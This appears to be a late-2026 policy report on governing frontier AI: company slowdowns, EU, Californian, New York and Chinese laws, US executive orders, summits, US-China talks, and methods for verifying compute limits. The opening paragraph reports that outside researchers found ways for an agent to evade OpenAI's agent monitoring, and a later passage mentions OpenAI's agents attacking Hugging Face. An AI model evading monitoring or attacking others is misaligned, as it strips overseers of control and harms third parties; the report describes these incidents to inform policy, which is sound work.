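Outside access has also led to at least one change at OpenAI. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring the training runs in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. It made that change without a legal order, which is some evidence against Karpf's argument, though fixing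 a gap in monitoring costs much less than delaying a product.

### Have the companies slowed down?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in mid-November. On 17 November the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These releases do not break Amodei's promises, since he never proposed to stop releasing models altogether. They are also weak evidence of the pace of development since September, because companies may have done much of the training before then.

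METR's estimate helps show how much six weeks might matter. If progress is twice as fast as before, a year with a six-week gap still contains 46 weeks of work, equal to 92 weeks at the old rate. Even if all the company's research stopped during the gap, which it will not, it would be advancing about 1.8 times as fast as it used to. METR's assessment covers October, so it provides no evidence on whether the measures announced in November have had any effect.

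Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Some readers doubt that it is a sacrifice. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replies that moving so many researchers to safety is expensive whatever the reason for the delay. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish how it used its computers during those weeks.

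Google DeepMind has shown fewer signs of slowing. Hassabis endorsed Amodei's plan in September, but on 29 November, the day before the second essay came out, the lab credited self-improvement for recent gains in its Gemini models.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called it "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organizers also cited the pause commitments Anthropic dropped in February. By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed, including safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster.

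In his second essay, twelve days later, Amodei defends Anthropic against the charge that it is racing. He argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top", because rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field and that Anthropic has made many mistakes, but thinks its record justifies the strategy. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic pulls its rivals into a race on speed as well as a race on safety, and that its safety standards are still far too low.

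There is some evidence for each of them. Within days of Amodei's essay, Altman promised to accept embedded evaluators, and two months later OpenAI had signed agreements with four organizations. Copying the six-week delay would be a much bigger sacrifice for a rival than accepting evaluators, and as of early December it was too soon to tell whether any would do it.

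## AI: what governments have made binding and what they have only discussed

Anthropic can end its six-week delay at any time, but the European Union's AI Act is binding, and officials can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover under it. The EU, China, California and New York have all passed binding laws on advanced AI, although New York's does not take effect until January 2027. These laws mostly deal with testing, disclosure and release, and none of them limits how powerful a model a company may build. Similarly, the notification treaty after Chernobyl required governments to report accidents but did not restrict reactors.

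### Europe's AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its toughest duties for developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could do serious harm across society. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

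In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that have not signed must still obey the law and show in some other way that they do.

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater, so a company with yearly sales of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market.

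In May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone the law's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. They also agreed to postpone the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to August 2028. The delays do not affect the rules for the most capable models.

The AI Act covers models that companies put on the European market, so it largely does not cover models they keep for their own research. Yet in 2026 company heads stressed the danger that these internal models would help build their successors.

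### California, New York and China

California's AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also covers models used only inside a company. Developers must send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in such use.

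Each AI company writes its own safety plan, as chemical companies do under their industry's Responsible Care code, but California can fine an AI company up to $1 million for violating its plan.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition before she signed the act that December.

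China controls release more tightly. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. Officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules. But the assessments deal heavily with banned political content, and the rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public.

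| Law | Main requirement | Strongest penalty | Does it limit development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | Test, reduce risks, report incidents | 3 per cent of turnover; withdrawal from the market | No, but officials can restrict release |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report incidents | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Publish a safety plan, report incidents | $3 million for repeated violations | No |
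| China's rules on generative AI | Pass an assessment and register before public release | Suspension of the service | No, but officials can block release |

All four belong on the "national law" rung of the ladder of commitment, or its European equivalent. The European and Chinese rules also count as binding action if the risky activity is selling dangerous models to the public. None of the four counts as binding action if the risky activity is building more powerful models.

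### The American order of June 2026

President Trump has tried to remove the state laws. In December 2025, after Republicans in Congress had failed to pass a moratorium on state regulation, he issued an executive order telling federal agencies to work against such laws (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). An executive order cannot repeal them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state rules on AI development (Reason, 2026).

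The administration's own policy changed after April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, printed in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a procedure for reviewing such models:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
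2. A developer may ask the government whether its model is one of them.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that hospitals or banks, for example, can repair their systems first.

A May draft of the order allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Every step is voluntary for developers, and the order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if large developers decline to take part or 30 days is too short to find the risks. The tests measure only hacking ability, so they would not show whether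 a model could escape human control or speed up AI research.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others met officials at the White House on 4 August and agreed to a framework for evaluating AI models. The framework is voluntary, and the administration has not published it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Information reported in early November that officials were still refusing to release details. Because the terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell when a company has broken its pledge.

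### How Washington took two models off the market

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. The department restored access on 1 July, after the company agreed to more safeguards.

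The department acted under export law, which normally controls the sale of goods such as weapons and advanced chips. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department, called the use of these controls on AI models unprecedented. For 19 days, the United States had a binding limit on two named models, though it did not restrict what Anthropic could train.

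On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Sam Altman called this "bad news". The public release followed on 9 July, after the administration approved it.

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although no single one does. In Conner's account, the president now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, though no law from Congress grants that power. Conner made the case again in Lawfare, a legal publication, in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

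Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. He wants Congress to grant that power for limited periods, with public disclosure and a right to go to court. He fears a president could otherwise favour friendly companies or demand political changes to a model in secret. The legal scholar J. Benton Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, similarly criticizes the June order for relying on broad presidential discretion and avoiding the usual rulemaking procedures.

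Conner also says that the export controls contradicted the order's promise not to require licences. They contradicted its spirit more than its text, because the promise covers only one section and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. The word "licensing" fits the summer of 2026, since OpenAI waited 13 days for permission that no law required. But an applicant for an ordinary licence can read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. The American system depends on companies' fear of being treated as Anthropic was, and officials can stop using that threat at any time.

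Opponents doubt that the controls can work at all. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) notes that the department did not restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although that model had similar hacking skills. In a British government test, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. Cody also argues that controls suit chips, which are heavy and come from few factories, but not models, which are files that anyone can send in seconds.

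That second argument is right about models whose weights are public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) observes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. But Anthropic keeps its weights on computers it controls, so it could switch off both models. The controls were enforceable against the company, and the harder problem was that users could turn to other models. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on American releases could help Chinese rivals.

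American export controls on chips come closer to limiting AI development, because training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips. Violations carry legal penalties, but the controls restrain only foreign developers, and the administration defends them as a way to keep the American lead.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed any of the bills that would set binding rules for frontier models. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that release an advanced model without taking part in federal testing. Conner names two more recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to write rules for restricting dangerous models.

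The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the only one of these proposals that would clearly limit AI development. It would outlaw AI that surpasses human abilities, as well as systems with traits that the sponsors regard as precursors. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal AI department. The magazine Reason objected in November that the list of precursor traits would make some existing AI illegal. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement is a priority for the next Congress.

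The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Summits since Bletchley

In November 2023 Britain invited governments and companies to Bletchley Park to discuss the dangers of frontier AI. Later summits had more participants, but their safety commitments became weaker.

| Summit | Who agreed | Main commitment |
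|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Study and address risks that could be "catastrophic" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, including one from China | Define intolerable risks and not develop or deploy a model that exceeds them |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | Make AI inclusive and sustainable |
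| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Spread access to AI and its economic benefits |

The companies' promise in Seoul was the closest any summit came to a limit on development. But each company chose its own thresholds, and no one could penalize it for crossing them. In New Delhi, leading companies promised instead to publish statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. On the ladder, the governments' declarations rank as statements and the companies' promises as voluntary pledges.

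According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, a November 2026 report by Stanford University's AI100 project, which assesses AI's effects on society every five years, found that the summits' declarations had no legal force and that discussion had moved from safety to economic benefits. The record of commitments supports both findings, but the summits also had useful results. Britain set up a government institute to test frontier models, the one that later measured GPT-5.5's hacking skills, and scientists began writing a regular international report on AI risks.

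Governments have negotiated one treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in 2024. It sets principles for protecting human rights and democracy, exempts national security, and puts no limit on frontier models.

### The United Nations and the Paris Call

AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, reports that a UN-backed scientific panel warned on 21 September that safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", but Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

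Two days later Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Amodei wanted governments to begin with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to check on one another and a worldwide alert system. Altman asked for incidents to be reported quickly and shared.

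Delangue was more worried that a few companies and countries would control AI. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, its staff could not use closed American models for defence because of the models' safeguards, so they used an openly available Chinese model. Pakistan's representative warned that measures taken in the name of safety must not deny poorer countries the technology. Developing countries had objected to limits on CFCs and fossil fuels for much the same reason.

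On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed another voluntary pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The AI Act already obliges the companies that signed to test their most capable models before selling them in Europe, so the alerts may be more useful than the promised testing.

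Al Jazeera reported that Guterres asked countries on 23 November to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The deadline is only a proposal, because he has no power to impose it.

Two days earlier, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva had agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to write a text, but that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Because the conference decides by consensus, either country could block the result. The rules would cover only weapons, not the general-purpose models that companies are racing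 to improve.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met at the White House on 24 September. The White House then announced a regular dialogue on AI, which the two governments agreed to call "super intelligence", and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Officials from the two countries had held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, without reaching an agreement.

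Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes beyond the November 2024 statement by President Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But China's published account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Either government would also find it very hard to check whether a person had approved an attack by the other.

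The agreement on military AI is a statement, and the United States and China have kept competing. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes. Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its chip rules, partly to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in other countries. In July, China launched its own AI cooperation organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

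### Groundwork or substitute

Supporters of the talks see them as a first step. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought small agreements could lead to closer cooperation because a catastrophe would harm both countries. Amodei's plan for the Security Council depends on the same idea, since governments would settle an easy question before trying a harder one that requires verification.

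The incident channel also has an encouraging precedent in the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in June 1963, a few weeks before they finished negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty. But the Cuban missile crisis had given both governments a reason to want both agreements, so the hotline may not have made the treaty easier to reach.

Critics answer that governments already know enough to act. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls for pacing in September but said they were not enough. He wants every country to license AI systems before companies build or release them, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt recursive self-improvement. The AI100 report is pessimistic because the United States and China both treat AI as a race they have to win.

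Some of the strongest evidence for the critics comes from the American government. After the September meeting, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) adds that Washington had also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. So at least one of the dialogue's two founders, the United States, does not want it to produce binding rules, just as it did not want the Forum on Forests to produce a treaty.

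But the dialogue cannot have caused American opposition to international rules, because Trump had rejected them at the UN before the dialogue was announced. People who want such rules have not yet stopped calling for them, either. Guterres set his one-year goal after both meetings between Trump and Xi, and Sanders renewed his demand for a ban in early December.

Inside the United States, the voluntary framework could more easily take the place of a law. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can either keep the voluntary approach or require testing before release. Companies that have joined the framework can argue that a law is unnecessary, as chemical companies did in 2002 when they lobbied against compulsory security rules.

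## Where the signs point for AI at the end of 2026

At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord gave American AI companies another voluntary agreement that they could cite when arguing against a law. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the White House was also considering giving the accord legal force, so it could still become a step towards binding rules.

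The table shows the scores for the eight signs in early December 2026, as applied to a binding limit on building more powerful AI. Rules that only require testing or disclosure do not count as limits here.

| Sign | United States | European Union | International |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named limit with a date | Yes. A bill in Congress would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development | No. The AI Act sets no ceiling on what companies may build | No. Guterres proposed a deadline for a framework, without a limit |
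| Leader already bound | No. State laws punish broken safety plans but do not restrict development | No. The United States leads, and it has no limit | No, for the same reason |
| Producers' interest | Yes. The heads of the largest companies support common rules | Yes. The same companies sell in Europe, and three signed its code of practice | Yes. Amodei wants limits that include China |
| Gain from acting alone | ? It depends on the American lead and the cost of losing it | No. Most development would continue elsewhere | ? American participation matters most, so the same doubt applies |
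| Detection | Yes. Officials could inspect data centres, demand records and question staff | ? The Commission can demand documents, but most training happens abroad | No. Satellites can find large data centres but cannot show what the chips are doing |
| Control of access | Yes. The Commerce Department has already shut off two models | Yes. The Commission can order a model off the market | No. No world body controls chips or markets |
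| Price for outsiders | No. Chip controls apply to China whether or not it limits AI | Yes. Companies that break the AI Act can lose the European market | No. Countries lose nothing by refusing to sign the declarations |
| Scheduled revision | ? California reviews its definitions every year, but there is no federal limit to revise | Yes. The AI Act requires regular reviews | No. There is no limit to revise |

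### Scores that a fair reader could change

People disagree about which existing AI the bill in Congress would ban, so "named limit" could be marked uncertain. The United States could also count as already bound because of its 19-day order against two Anthropic models, although that order did not limit training.

American detection is less certain than "yes" suggests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence its evaluators saw inside the company had several plausible interpretations. The evaluators were judging how much AI speeds up research, which is harder than finding out whether a large training run took place.

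Internationally, control of access could be a "yes" because the United States and its allies make most advanced chips. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would also penalize outsiders by restricting their access to chips and cloud computing. But researchers wrote it, and governments have agreed on far less. MeriTalk reports that the declaration from the New Delhi summit stressed "industry-led voluntary measures".

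Producers' interest matters most because it was the only sign that matched the outcomes of all five historical cases. Assuming a 20 per cent chance of lasting limits to begin with, the chance rises to 44 per cent if that interest is present and falls to 6 per cent if it is absent.

AI companies have shown some support for limits. Amodei has proposed a law with speed limits on AI research, and other company heads support slowing down in principle. But Amodei also calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In the three successful cases, producers could continue in another form, with new coolants, underground tests or safer laboratories. AI companies could keep selling the models they have, but their customers and investors expect better ones. Their support would be more convincing if they backed a particular limit before knowing whether their rivals would accept it.

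AI companies have at least begun to discuss what to measure. In November OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Companies would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became much more capable.

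### What inspectors could measure

Most proposals for checking compliance with an international limit start with chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into tracking new chips, finding undeclared ones and checking what the declared ones are used for.

New chips are the easiest to track. Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures almost all of those chips, and three firms supply the fast memory they need. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip and follow it to a registered data centre.

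Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

The size of a data centre largely determines whether satellites can find it. One with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. One with the power of 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with the power of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Deliberate concealment would make data centres harder to find.

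Inspectors could check what the chips in a known data centre are doing by measuring its power use. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls as they switch. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to detect this pattern with a meter outside the operator's control. In simulations, the method caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

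The best disguise, varying the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small-scale runs, the disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 per cent. But the power readings were simulated, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

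In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a related idea on a real chip. A sensor on the power cable recorded the current the chip drew during permitted work, and a program then looked for anything different. The program detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

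An operator could still defeat the system by running forbidden training while inspectors made their reference recordings. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm level, the program completely missed one type of hidden training and gave no warning that it was failing. The experiment was also limited to a single chip and a very small model.

Inspectors could start with simpler methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says they could count chips and install cameras immediately if governments let them in. In an earlier case of on-site inspection, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). But access lasts only as long as the host allows it.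 Russia halted American inspections of its nuclear forces in August 2022, according to Wasil and colleagues.

AI companies would also worry about trade secrets. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined inspected shared code and ran it on private data without revealing that data to each other. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

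### What cheaper training does to verification

Falling compute requirements for training could make these methods less useful before governments put them in place. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that many needed far fewer (凤凰网, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements with a strict ceiling on training. Two set it at 10²⁷ operations, which would have allowed all the Claude models under 10²⁶.

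If an H100 carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 H100s would need about nine and a half months to perform 10²⁶ operations. If better methods cut the computing required by a factor of ten, 1,000 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time, at a site that satellites would probably miss.

On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for treaties that rely on monitoring computing power. A reply noted that McCandlish had said "most" models, so the strongest may have used more.

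Limits on research would be even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that about half the innovations behind two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments that needed fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers still need bigger tests, which are easier to detect.

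Detection for a treaty therefore scores "no" at the end of 2026. The score could become "yes" if governments soon installed meters and admitted inspectors, and if frontier training still needed large sites when they did.

### Whether a country gains by slowing down alone

A country that slows its own companies reduces the risk from their systems, but its rivals may catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) suggests that this may take longer than the length of the country's lead, which Amodei treats as the limit. In the paper's model, a follower is six months behind and initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up.

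Slowing down can also backfire. In Gan's model, some limits on the leading country make its own work safer but increase the danger to the world, because the other country catches up when both have very capable systems.

Whether officials favor slowing down alone can depend on how bad they think losing the race would be. Suppose that slowing alone reduces the chance of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points but raises the chance of losing the lead by 20. The country gains if losing the lead is less than a quarter as bad as a catastrophe. An official who expects the winner to dominate the world may think the two are almost equally bad and keep racing, while one who expects several countries to share the technology would probably slow down.

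Trump's comment that "whoever wins AI, wins" fits the first view. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), he has also repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. He would therefore see little benefit in slowing down to offset the loss. The American position on ozone did not depend on this kind of judgement, because no country could gain power over the United States by making more CFCs.

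In Gan's model, a joint pause makes both countries better off, but each could gain by secretly restarting. This danger grows during the pause because both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme could catch up faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years, which leaves less time to respond to cheating.

In Gan's main example, monitoring is worth its cost to both countries for 18.9 months. Halving the cost extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the start. By comparison, a plan by the AI Futures Project, a research group, calls for a five-year pause. Gan's figures come from an invented scenario with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed, so they cannot show how long a real pause would last. The more general point, that a pause becomes harder to police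 as chips accumulate, depends less on that assumption.

China could also see a pause as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Hatz cites research suggesting that the Soviet Union had a similar reason for rejecting the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. On this account, the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after each had become vulnerable to the other.

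### How quickly rules arrived, and how quickly AI may

Broad agreement on AI dates from 2023, the year of the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. The table's last column shows when AI would get a binding limit if each historical delay were repeated, starting in 2023.

| Case | First broad agreement | Binding rule | Years between | Same delay from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1975 | 1976, NIH guidelines | 1 | 2024 |
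| Gain-of-function research | 2012 | 2013, US funding review | 1 | 2024 |
| Nuclear testing | 1958 | 1963, Limited Test Ban Treaty | 5 | 2028 |
| Ozone depletion | 1980 | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 7 | 2030 |
| Climate change | 1985 | 1997, Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 2035 |

National laws can take effect faster than treaties, as the American ban on spray cans did. Kyoto took another eight years to enter into force, and counting to that point would move the climate date to 2043. Counting from September 2026, when company heads agreed to slow down, would add three years to every date.

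In Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the comparison is with Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. How much this slowness matters depends on how fast AI advances, and the forecasts differ widely:

- **Shane Legg**, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent, Digg reported in November 2026. Legg uses the term for AI that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can.
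- **Dwarkesh Patel**, a podcaster, wrote that month in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.
- **Ege Erdil**, a researcher, gave about a 20 per cent chance, in a debate that Patel published on 27 November, that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

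If Legg is right, even a treaty reached as quickly as the test ban would probably come too late to govern the first such systems. A treaty that took as long as the Montreal Protocol would arrive in 2030, about when Patel expects AI to surpass most experts. If Erdil's median estimate is right, governments could take as long as they did over the Kyoto Protocol and still have five years left, provided the treaty took effect quickly.

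If governments act on Patel's forecast and it is wrong, they will have slowed useful research too early, perhaps with limits based on the wrong measure. They could relax those limits later, as NIH did with recombinant DNA, but the delay to new medicines would already have done harm. If they rely on Erdil's median and progress is faster, they will be writing rules for systems that companies already have, and smaller training sites may be harder to find. Even Erdil's forecast includes a one-in-five chance of a very early explosion, which is enough to justify preparing inspections now.

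The AI Futures Project's plan, in which the United States and China agree to avoid a race in 2029, is a proposal rather than a forecast. The 44 per cent estimate from the historical cases is no better a guide to the near future, because it covers ten years.

A binding limit in 2027 looks unlikely. A federal law would need the signature of a president who rejected a slowdown in September, or two-thirds of both houses of Congress to override a veto. The EU has spent the past year delaying parts of its existing law. An effective treaty would need both the United States and China to agree.

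### What to watch in 2027

Where no event is scheduled, the dates below are deadlines for checking whether something has happened.

| Date in 2027 | Event or threshold | Effect on the chance of a binding limit |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Anthropic is due to have started its delayed pretraining | Up if a main rival has announced a similar delay; down if none has |
| 30 June | A bill to restrict recursive self-improvement passes a committee in the new Congress | Up for the United States |
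| 2 August | Models on the European market before August 2025 must comply with the AI Act | Up for the EU if the Commission has fined a frontier developer or withdrawn a model |
| 30 September | The White House accord is a year old | Up if it has legal force; down if companies are using it to oppose a law |
| 23 November | Guterres's deadline for a global framework | Up if governments agree on a specific limit; down if they agree only on principles |
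| 31 December | The United States and China let each other's inspectors count chips in at least one data centre | Up sharply for a treaty |
| 31 December | A team detects disguised training in a real data centre with at least 1,000 chips | Up for a treaty |
| 31 December | A developer trains a model as capable as the best of 2026 with fewer than 10²⁵ operations | Down for a treaty based on computing power |

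Chip inspections should change a forecast most, because both governments would have to give up real secrecy. A committee vote should change it much less, because a bill can stall afterwards, as the chemical plant security bill did in 2002.
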